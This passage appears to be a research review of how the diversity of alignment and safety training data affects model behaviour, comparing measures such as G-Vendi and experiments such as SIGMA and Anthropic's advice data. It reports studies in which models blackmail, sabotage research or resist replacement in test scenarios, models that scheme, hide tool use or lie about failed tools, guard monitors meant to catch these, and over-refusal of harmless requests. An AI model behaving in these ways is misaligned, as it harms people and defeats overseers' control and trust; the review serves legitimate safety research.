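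No one appears to have replicated the NovelSum correlations on independently built instruction-tuning datasets. The closest follow-up concerns pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from general text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of selecting web pages for a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The paper's own method produced the most diverse data according to NovelSum and six other measures, and the highest average accuracy on seven language tests. It beat random selection by 0.5 percentage points when half the pages were kept and by 1.25 points when 40% were kept. Because all seven measures ranked the same dataset first, the experiment can't show which of them predicts performance best.

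*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) instead measures diversity against reference data. It first matches each item in a dataset to the nearest item in a reference set. It then matches the two sets again, requiring every reference item to get an equal share of the matches. The more this requirement increases the average distance, the lower the diversity score. Suppose the reference set has equal numbers of requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm, and the dataset covers only fraud. Every item has a close match at first, but the second matching has to pair some fraud requests with requests about weapons and self-harm, which lowers the score. In this report's terms, the score measures coverage.

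The researchers tested the diversity score on seven sets of synthetic mathematics problems, made by rewriting between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in the GSM8K training set. The score had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy of a small Llama model trained on each set. This test is much easier than the one in the NovelSum study, because the number of original problems determined how varied each set was. Any measure that tracked that number would probably have done about as well.

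Both studies rely on a single score, but a developer could also combine many weak signals. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of fine-tuning from 24 features. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, type-token ratio, share of near-duplicates and variety of answers. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 training steps. On 370 unseen fine-tuning runs, 95% of the predictions were within three percentage points of the true score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. This suggests that a short trial run can supply information that the dataset alone lacks. Since the features include early training losses, the accuracy doesn't show that diversity was responsible.

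None of these experiments tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or uses tools safely. MT-bench and AlpacaEval mainly reward helpful answers, so a model could score well on both and still write a convincing phishing email on request. Luo and colleagues come closest to testing aligned behaviour with an additional experiment on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. However, their method predicts the score from all the features together, so it does not isolate the effect of diversity.

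## Is it better to measure what a model learns from each example?

Two prompts can look different and still teach a model the same thing. A model that has learned to refuse a blunt request for a phishing email may learn almost nothing from refusing the same request inside a long story about an office intern. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han et al., 2025) therefore compares examples by how training on each one would change a model. Its score, G-Vendi, predicted performance on unfamiliar mathematics and reasoning tests better than embedding-based scores did.

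### From gradients to a score

A language model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the loss is $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which is large when the model finds the answer improbable. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, showing how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased. A training step on example $z$ moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance against the gradient, to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla \ell(z;\theta)$. If the step is small, the loss on another example $z'$ falls by about

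$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\, \nabla \ell(z;\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z';\theta)$$

The dot product of two gradients therefore estimates how much training on one example helps with the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, $\eta$ is 0.1 and the gradient of $z$ is (2, 1). Training on $z$ lowers the loss of an example with gradient (1, 1) by about 0.3, leaves the loss of one with gradient (−1, 2) about the same, and raises the loss of one with gradient (−1, −1).

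G-Vendi takes four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each example under a small "proxy" model. Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about half a billion parameters, without training it further.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1, so that the dot product becomes cosine similarity. An example that the proxy already handles well then counts as much as a hard one.
3. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix of 1s and −1s to reduce it to 1,024 numbers. After rescaling, this changes each cosine similarity by only about 0.03 on average.
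4. Compute the Vendi Score, the effective number based on similarities between all pairs.

The projection reduces the computation needed for the last step. For 100,000 examples, the eigenvalues come from a table with about a million entries instead of ten billion. The projection also caps the score at 1,024, although Jung and colleagues describe G-Vendi as unbounded.

The Vendi Score treats opposite directions as the same, so G-Vendi counts two examples with exactly opposite gradients as duplicates, even though they undo each other's effect. A safety dataset could contain such conflicting examples if its annotators disagreed about a borderline request and paired one copy with a refusal and another with a helpful answer.

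The score also treats every possible test item as equally likely. That is reasonable when developers can't foresee the tests, but it means G-Vendi, like the Hill numbers, doesn't account for severity.

Independent evidence supports scoring a dataset as a whole instead of adding up the value of its examples. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, built groups of synthetic texts whose examples were about equally useful individually but came from between 1 and 20 clusters of subjects. The groups' joint effects on a model differed widely. Choosing groups by joint effect improved the model's free-form answers by 16.9%, compared with 6.3% when choosing by individual effects. However, most of this advantage came from one reading test, where it disappeared when the groups were twice as large.

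### Three hundred training sets

To separate diversity from size and quality, Jung and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write 1.5 million examples for each of two tasks. One was mathematics, with new problems based on GSM8K and a harder collection called MATH. The other was natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither.

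The researchers drew 300 training sets from these pools, with 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples for mathematics and 10,000 or 50,000 for NLI. Because random samples of the same size would all have had similar diversity, they also raised diversity by sampling evenly across clusters, lowered it by growing sets from a few similar examples, and mixed the results. They did this with both gradients and embeddings, which avoids favouring G-Vendi from the start.

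They then trained a small model on each set, using Llama-3.2-1B for mathematics and DeBERTa-v3-large for NLI. They tested each model on seven benchmarks for its task, none of which were sources of the training data, and divided its accuracy on each benchmark by that of the same base model trained on the whole pool. A model that gets 30% on a benchmark where the whole-pool model gets 40% scores 0.75. The table gives Spearman correlations between diversity and average performance. The mathematics results are for sets of 100,000 examples.

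| Measure | Mathematics, OOD | NLI, OOD | Mathematics, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Entropy of the skills each problem needs | 0.81 | – | 0.70 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Average perplexity (how surprising a model finds the text) | −0.63 | 0.60 | −0.34 |

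G-Vendi came first on both tasks, but its lead over the Vendi Score of embeddings was small on NLI. The embedding model was 14 times larger than the proxy, so G-Vendi's lead doesn't come from using a more powerful model.

This evidence is stronger than the NovelSum study's because it covers several times as many datasets, and G-Vendi has few settings that the researchers could have adjusted to fit the results. However, including deliberately narrow sets may have raised the correlations, as including duplicated sets may have done in the NovelSum study. Some of the "out-of-distribution" tests also involve modest changes. For example, the mathematics benchmark GSM-IC consists of GSM8K problems with irrelevant sentences added.

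Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation depends on carefully controlling quality. They warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets from completely different sources, but a developer choosing between published safety datasets would want to make that comparison.

Diversity often mattered more than size on the out-of-distribution tests. Some diverse sets of 10,000 examples beat less diverse sets of 100,000, and the best sets of 100,000 recovered up to 80% of the performance of the model trained on all 1.5 million. Size mattered more on the in-distribution tests. Among sets of 100,000, a G-Vendi below about 40 hurt performance, but more diversity above that level didn't reliably help. A developer who tests only on held-out items from the training collection could therefore wrongly conclude that diversity makes little difference.

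### Looking diverse and being diverse

In persona-based generation, a developer asks a language model to write each example with a different person in mind, such as a beekeeper or a tax lawyer. Jung and colleagues used this technique to build two sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems but only 100 personas, so it had many patterns of reasoning and few settings. DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The table shows results for subsets of each.

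| Dataset and size | OOD performance | G-Vendi | Vendi Score of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason, 10,000 | 54.8 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| DiversePersona, 10,000 | 38.2 | 51.9 | 24.5 |
| DiverseReason, 50,000 | 63.5 | 103.6 | 30.8 |
| DiversePersona, 50,000 | 42.1 | 87.9 | 31.2 |

At 10,000 examples, the embedding score ranked the persona set first, although that set gave much worse results. At 50,000, the two sets' embedding scores were practically tied, since the difference of 0.4 is smaller than the variation between runs. G-Vendi ranked the better set first at both sizes.

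The experiment shows that an embedding score can increase when only the setting of the problems changes, but a much simpler measure, the number of seed problems, would also have identified the better dataset. DiverseReason had 100 times as many seeds, and a developer who kept a record of them could just count them.

G-Vendi fails when the sets being compared differ in size. Training on 10,000 examples from DiverseReason produced a better model than training on 50,000 from DiversePersona, despite a lower G-Vendi score (63 against 88). It is also unclear why the score grows so much with size. With gradients of 1,024 numbers, 10,000 random examples should score within roughly 5% of 50,000 from the same source, yet DiverseReason's score rose from 63 to 104 between those sizes. Perhaps the smaller subsets weren't random samples.

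Jung and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of individual problems to show what gradients capture. One problem is to find how many Pokémon cards three children have, given how each child's number relates to another's. Its nearest neighbour by embedding is also about Pokémon cards, while its nearest neighbour by gradient is about lemons but has the same chain of comparisons. The nearest neighbour by gradient of a problem about coins in a piggy bank is about stocks and bonds, and both problems require finding two unknown amounts.

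Similar wording could also explain these examples. In all three that the paper prints, the solution to the gradient neighbour opens much like the original's, while the solution to the embedding neighbour opens differently. The solutions to the piggy-bank problem and its gradient neighbour both open with "To solve the problem, we start by". Wording should affect the gradient, because the loss is computed on the answer. In mathematics this may do little harm, since the wording of a solution largely follows its method. The paper also prints some clusters with a shared line of reasoning, but these were chosen because they were easy to interpret, and according to the paper many others were not.

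### Generating data for sparse regions

Prismatic Synthesis, the method that gives the paper its title, uses gradients to decide which new examples to keep. It repeats three steps:

1. Group the existing examples into clusters by their gradients, with one cluster for every 100 examples.
2. Show a language model a few existing examples and have it write new ones.
3. Keep only the new examples that fall into the smaller half of the clusters.

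For mathematics, Jung and colleagues expanded a set of 94,000 problems to a million. A 32-billion-parameter model solved each new problem three times, and they kept the problems for which at least two answers matched. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting data averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions from a 671-billion-parameter model, averaged 72.8%. The two models had different teachers and different training problems, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of diversity.

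In a more informative comparison of generation methods, persona-based generation gave the best results below 5,000 examples but soon levelled off. At 50,000 to 100,000 examples it was no better than generation without personas, while Prismatic Synthesis kept improving. The researchers generated only 100,000 examples with each of the simpler methods, so it is unknown how those methods would perform at a million.

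The paper doesn't report a version of Prismatic Synthesis that clusters examples by embedding. Discarding new examples from crowded regions may work with any sensible measure of similarity, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the filtering than for using gradients to measure similarity.

### What would have to hold for alignment data?

Mathematics problems have right answers, which lets developers filter out bad examples by majority vote. In alignment, agreement is weaker evidence that a response is right. If a model refuses a harmless question about medication three times out of three, filtering by majority vote keeps the mistaken refusal. Filtering matters more when a developer selects for unusual gradients, because a wrong answer can also have an unusual gradient. Prismatic Synthesis might therefore collect errors along with neglected situations.

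The proxy must also respond to data much as the model the developer wants to train does. G-Vendi passed some tests of this. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, its correlation with performance was 0.90 with the usual proxy and 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but only 0.77 with a version of the usual proxy without instruction tuning. More diverse sets also led to better results in three different trained models, though this check used only five datasets.

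Proxy models may be less reliable when they are much smaller than the target. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes to training data generally had very similar effects on models up to 175 times smaller than the target, but that models 370 times smaller tended to predict those effects poorly. A half-billion-parameter proxy could easily be more than 370 times smaller than a leading company's model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) adds that conclusions from proxies can fail when other training settings change, and that only experiments at the larger scale can reveal these failures.

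Small models may also respond to the wrong features of a text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used gradients to find the training texts that most influenced a model's output. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts shared short runs of words with the example but had little or no connection to it in meaning. The top texts for a model with 52 billion parameters shared abstract themes with the example.

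This matters for refusals because the same sentence can follow a request about phishing and one about nerve agents. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar the answers alone make the gradients. Chen, Hao and colleagues computed gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat for three groups of 200 examples and measured the share of the gradients' total squared length that lay along the ten strongest directions. They then subtracted each group's average gradient and measured again. G-Vendi's eigenvalues correspond to the same directions, except that G-Vendi first scales each gradient to length 1. The share therefore also limits how high a Vendi Score could be.

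| Examples | Share in top ten directions | Share after subtracting the average | Highest possible Vendi Score (before subtracting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, helpful answers | 0.29 | 0.24 | 148 |
| The same prompts, refusals | 0.57 | 0.32 | 70 |
| Harmful prompts, the same refusals | 0.78 | 0.59 | 32 |

Replacing helpful answers to the same prompts with refusals nearly doubled the concentration of the gradients. The same refusals produced even more concentrated gradients when they followed harmful prompts, so wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

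A developer could also raise a gradient-based score by rewording refusals, without adding any new situations. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) paired the same 80 harmful prompts with sets of short refusals that used between 1 and 16 different opening words. The gradients' stable rank, which is the Vendi Score of infinite order if all gradients have equal length, rose with the number of opening words. The experiment used one model with a billion parameters and the loss on only the first word or word piece of each refusal. The effect on G-Vendi, which uses the whole answer, would probably be smaller.

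Repetitive refusals may deserve the low score G-Vendi gives them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that training on fixed refusals behaves like teaching a model one answer regardless of the prompt. If so, the model learns much the same thing from each example, however varied the requests are. Varied answers may also have other benefits. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derived that later fine-tuning should undo alignment more strongly when the earlier data were less diverse, and its experiments were consistent with this.

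But varying the wording of examples is a poor substitute for varying their content. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) replaced a stock refusal with 15 phrasings and left the explanations after it unchanged. The trained models became more willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. Models trained on the explanations alone did even better, without any varied refusal phrasings.

Developers could reduce the influence of stock phrases by subtracting the average gradient before computing G-Vendi. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, this removed most of the difference between refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless prompts. Subtracting the average may also remove something the examples share for good reason, so developers need to test the method against the model's behaviour.

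No published study appears to have tested whether G-Vendi predicts the behaviour of models trained on safety data. Researchers have used gradients on such data for other purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compared the gradients of examples in the Tulu 3 collection with those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar. This method is meant to find examples that make a model less safe, and does not measure how varied the remaining examples are.

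In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that gradients depend on one version of one model and transfer poorly to others. The results with different proxies only partly address this objection. Their alternative uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The method lists the task-relevant features that appear in a large reference collection, then calculates the share of them that a dataset activates. This share had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with performance. The researchers tried the method on detecting toxic text, training reward models and following instructions. Like any measure of coverage, it will overlook harms missing from its reference collection.

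Researchers could test G-Vendi directly by building four safety datasets of equal size, one for each combination of few or many kinds of situation with uniform or varied refusals. They would train a model on each dataset, then test it on new kinds of harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them. If G-Vendi rose mainly with the variety of refusals while behaviour improved mainly with the variety of situations, developers would have to correct the score for style before using it to choose safety data.

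## Does more varied alignment training make good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Several research teams have made alignment training more varied and then tested the models in unfamiliar situations, without computing a diversity score. Behaviour often improved, but most of these experiments also changed something else, such as the quality of the answers, the amount of data or how closely the training resembled the test. Some of those changes affected behaviour more than variety did.

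### Anthropic's advice data

Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training to stop it from misbehaving in fictional scenarios called honeypots. In three of these, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, it took the misaligned action an average of 22% of the time across the three.

The first training data was very similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and could reach it unethically, for example by sabotaging a competing system. A language model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered the rate only to 15%.

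Improving the answers helped much more. When generating them, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's message. The best version told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. In the resulting answers, the model more often reasoned about the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

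They then built a dataset that was much less like the test. In these conversations the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma: they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and they ask for advice. Claude drafted and revised each prompt, starting from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Claude then answered the prompt, following extra instructions in the system prompt, and rewrote its answer after being given the relevant section of the constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots.

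| Training data | How Claude produced the answers | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 22% |
| Honeypots | No special instructions | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots | Extra instructions | 30 million | 3% |
| Honeypots | Extra instructions | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice | Extra instructions, no rewriting | about 3 million | 19% |
| Advice | Extra instructions, then rewriting | 3 million | about 1% |

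Rewriting the answers mattered most. Without it, the advice data barely helped, even though the prompts were just as different from the test. Skipping the prompt revision raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a run that combined honeypot prompts with rewritten answers, so it is unclear whether advice would still do better if the answers were equally good. They also didn't compare advice on a few kinds of dilemma with advice on many, so the experiment can't show how much variety contributed.

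Training on data far from the test also keeps the test informative. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of failures than the honeypots, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, beating the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which a developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have missed.

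Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although nobody wrote the stories with blackmail in mind. The gains from documents, advice and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a score) added up. The researchers cite this as evidence that diverse alignment data are important, but each addition also increased the amount of training.

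### Tools that the model never needs

A separate experiment by Kutasov and colleagues comes closer to changing variety alone. Their simple training environments covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers left the user's messages unchanged, added descriptions of tools the model could call but that were never useful for the task, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts were meant to describe a situation in which helping with the request would be acceptable.

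The model improved faster on the honeypots when its training mixed these environments with the simple ones. The reported effect was small but significant. New subjects can't explain it, because the users asked for the same things as before. However, the honeypots also involve tools, so the training became more like the test. The tools and system prompts were also changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

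The original environments already covered a variety of topics, and a diversity score computed from the users' messages would have been the same before and after the change. Developers should therefore measure the variety of whole training examples, including system prompts, tools and the number of turns.

### OpenAI's beneficial traits

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which found that training on health data alone improved behaviour in other fields, also tested a much broader dataset. The researchers defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and combined them with 12 domains, including law, education and engineering. A language model wrote a conversation for each combination it received, along with criteria for grading the answer. In one example, a user wants to update the software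 of warehouse robots just to make their lights look brighter for a VIP visit. A good answer avoids a fleet-wide update and plans for failure.

These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and three tests showed a significant decline.

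The health-only model did better on 17 of 19 tests, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The two averages come from different sets of tests, so they don't show that one domain works better than twelve. A model trained without any health or science conversations also improved on health tests, so the transfer worked in the other direction too.

The results depended on what the training rewarded. The researchers trained another model on the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It improved significantly on none of the ten tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. Both models had the same prompts, so no measure of prompt diversity could have predicted the difference.

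The researchers also examined two less welcome explanations. The first is that the model refused more often. Its refusal rate did rise, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But among cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The second is that the model had learned to recognize tests and behave well in them. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, which should be harder to recognize, it beat the comparison model on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

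### Does bad behaviour spread further from more examples?

The question can also be tested with bad behaviour. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to behave badly in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. If variety helps good behaviour spread, training on more distinct bad examples might also make bad behaviour spread further. But changing the number of examples also changes how thoroughly the model learns each one. If one model sees 6,000 examples of insecure code once and another sees 1,000 examples six times, the second will probably fit its examples more closely, even though both train for the same number of steps.

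In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases, broad misalignment grew as the model fit the narrow training data more closely, as measured by a falling loss. They warn that many claims about which data cause the most misalignment overlook simple training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They also tried several schedules for changing the learning rate during training, but none gave a clearly better aligned model at the same loss.

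The length of training matters too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of the 12 open models they tested. They report that it appears late, when the model has almost finished learning the narrow task. A fair test of the effect of the number of distinct examples would therefore compare models at equal loss as well as after equally long training. Tests of good behaviour would need the same comparisons, because a larger and more varied alignment dataset usually means more training steps.

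Zhang and colleagues also built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and the other with the most downvoted. Both datasets made models more misaligned in general, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. As in OpenAI's comparison of rewards, the outcomes differed even though the prompts were equally varied.

### Planning the decision before the scenario

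A dataset can have many settings but only a few underlying decisions. For example, a model might decline to falsify a hospital record, a shipping log and a school report for the same reason each time. In *SIGMA* (2026), Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University try to avoid this by planning the decisions first. In their method, also called SIGMA, the model to be trained generates the data itself, guided by a written specification of how it should behave.

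A model first writes contrasts, which are phrases of at most a dozen words that name an honest way to act and a tempting alternative, without any setting. It is instructed to vary what the actor knows, who relies on the actor and what pressure the actor faces, and to return fewer contrasts than requested if it runs out of new ones. The model then develops each contrast into a scenario in one of 12 domains, adapted from OpenAI's list. After a separate check removed repetitive scenarios, 935 remained.

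The model turns each scenario into pairs of prompts that differ in one decisive fact. In one pair, an AI system that manages ecological records would run faster if it kept an old dataset in its working memory. The project leader permits this in one version but authorizes only a single analysis in the other. A model that always keeps the data, or never does, will get one of the two wrong.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6-27B on its own best answers to these prompts, all in single-turn conversations. They tested the model on Agentic Misalignment, a set of scenarios in which an AI email assistant faces replacement and could blackmail someone, leak data or let a person die. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks with tools, the harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while performance on similar harmless tasks stayed the same.

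The next table shows how several training sets affected the rate on Agentic Misalignment. An "attempt" is one try at turning a scenario into a pair of prompts.

| Training data | Number of prompts | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 79.1% |
| SIGMA, one attempt per scenario | at most 1,870 | 9.8% |
| SIGMA, two attempts | at most 3,740 | 1.1% |
| SIGMA, four attempts | at most 7,480 | 3.3% |
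| SIGMA, eight attempts | 14,274 | 3.8% |
| Prompts written directly for the same domains | 14,976 | 11.6% |
| STAR-1 with added harmless requests | about 1,900 | 27.2% |

Zhang and colleagues increased the number of attempts per scenario from two to eight, which roughly quadrupled the data without a clear benefit, as expected if later prompts from a scenario mostly repeated earlier ones. This suggests that new scenarios would help more than new versions of old ones, but they kept the number of scenarios fixed, so they did not test this.

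The directly written prompts give the best indication of whether planning helps, since they came from the same model and list of domains. Their rate was 11.6%, worse than the 3.8% for the full SIGMA data. But SIGMA also checks and revises every task and selects the best of 16 answers. In a version that used reinforcement learning, skipping the checks and revisions raised the rate from 9.0% to 20.3%, so quality control could account for much of SIGMA's advantage. None of the main experiments removed only the planning of contrasts.

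Models trained on STAR-1, the small safety dataset balanced across harm categories, did much worse than models trained on a SIGMA dataset of about the same size. STAR-1's answers came from a different model, which may explain part of the gap. Its subject matter is also further from that of the test, Agentic Misalignment. STAR-1 consists of harmful requests from users, while one of SIGMA's three themes is AI systems with an incentive to protect their goals or avoid oversight. For models trained on SIGMA, the test therefore has a new format but not an entirely new subject.

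### Identical data, different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) changed how models generalized without changing the fine-tuning data. After general training on text and before fine-tuning, they trained the model on synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B were fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a belief in affordable products, and the other on documents that explained them by an attachment to American culture. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second agreed more often with pro-American political positions.

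The two fine-tuning datasets are identical, so any diversity measure would give them the same score. The examples alone didn't determine which value the model should learn. Adding examples in which the two values conflict, such as a cheap imported cheese and an expensive American one, could settle this, but adding more cheeses that fit both explanations would not.

The method also worked in a more realistic setting. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and goals, and fine-tuned two models on ordinary conversations that followed it. On Agentic Misalignment, the documents and fine-tuning together reduced the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included the model's reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14% respectively.

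The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. Li and colleagues varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did as well as models without them that had 10 to 60 times as much fine-tuning data. Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents when it had enough examples that included reasoning, so a large amount of fine-tuning data could replace the documents on this test.

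Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding a specification of five rules. One version explained the reasons for each rule, and the other, equal in length, split each rule into many more specific ones. The specific rules name more situations, so they resemble an attempt at coverage. Both versions reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing the model from twisting its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the original five rules, 12% with the specific rules and 2% with explanations. In the SIGMA study, by contrast, specifications based on values and on detailed rules performed about equally well.

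### Adding six kinds of failure

A more varied training set is more likely to contain examples that resemble the test. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate this effect from the effect of variety itself. The researchers trained guard models, classifiers that read a conversation and flag it if it looks unsafe. The original training data excluded seven kinds of failure, which the researchers could then add or hold out.

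For each held-out kind of failure, they trained six separate classifiers, each with one of the other six kinds added to its data. They counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. This count includes failures caught because two kinds are similar, since training on one form of deception about tools helped with another. They then trained a single classifier on all six kinds together. If variety has a benefit of its own, this classifier should catch failures that all six separate classifiers miss.

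The table shows the share caught for six of the seven kinds, using Gemma 2 2B, the smallest Gemma model tested. Each classifier's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Held-out failure | Original training | Any of six separate classifiers | One classifier trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 27.4% | 46.3% | 44.1% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.1% | 16.7% | 8.0% |
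| Hiding the use of tools | 0.0% | 7.5% | 22.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Scheming | 14.4% | 36.1% | 70.2% |
| Extreme sycophancy (flattery) | 35.8% | 49.7% | 42.7% |

Training on all six kinds together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use. On the other four, it made little difference or did worse than the separate classifiers. The larger Gemma 2 9B also gained most on scheming and hidden tool use, and the two methods performed similarly on most other kinds. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on diverse data alone to deal with unforeseen failures.

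The comparison is somewhat unfair to varied training, because six classifiers that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%, while the single classifier flags only 1%. At an equal rate of false alarms, the single classifier would probably have looked better. But the difference in false alarms doesn't explain the result for insecure code, which every version missed almost completely. The experiment also tests only how well classifiers recognize bad behaviour, and a model might learn to behave well in a situation more or less easily than a classifier learns to judge it.

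### When generalization is only refusal

A model can do well on tests of harmful requests by refusing anything that looks suspicious. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as targeted propaganda, but wanted it to keep answering factual questions about politics. They trained one version only on harmful political prompts paired with refusals.

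| Result | Before training | After four passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful political requests | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety tests | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The third result shows that after training on a single topic, the model was useless for many legitimate requests. From the first two results alone, the training would appear to have generalized almost perfectly. Someone who compared a narrow dataset with a varied one using only harmful requests could therefore easily rank the narrow one first.

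The SIGMA study contains another example of refusals making a model look safer than it is. One of its tests measures how often a model pursues goals such as avoiding shutdown. The untrained model did so in 56.6% of scenarios when it reasoned before answering but only 17.1% with reasoning turned off, a drop that Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues attribute to more refusals. The trained SIGMA model scored 19.7% with reasoning on, so the untrained model with reasoning off could look safer than the trained one. But the trained model refused only 0.8% of harmless requests on XSTest, so its better behaviour elsewhere doesn't appear to come from blanket refusal.

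López-Ávila and colleagues reduced false refusals by adding about 5,000 harmless political requests that resembled harmful ones. They tested this in a version of the training that had not retried failed prompts. On new pairs of harmful and harmless requests, false refusals fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. In a different comparison, replacing another dataset's answers to harmless prompts with the model's own verified answers reduced refusals on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%.

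Embedding-based diversity measures can undervalue harmless counterparts to harmful prompts. A request for a neutral summary of a candidate's tax policy and a request for misleading propaganda about it share a subject and much of their wording. Their embeddings may be very close, so adding the harmless version would hardly raise a Vendi Score, and near-duplicate removal might delete it. Yet the pair shows the model where refusal should stop. Developers should therefore remove duplicates only within groups of prompts that call for the same behaviour.

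The study also found that the usual way of producing training examples can drop many harmful prompts, a gap that can't be seen in the finished data. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed the model to refuse each harmful prompt and used a classifier to check that it had. The usual procedure drops a prompt if the first attempt fails, which would have removed 8,009 prompts, or 19.9% of the pool. These may be the prompts on which the model most needs training, because it did not clearly refuse them even when told to. Retrying with progressively stronger instructions left only 79 prompts without a refusal.

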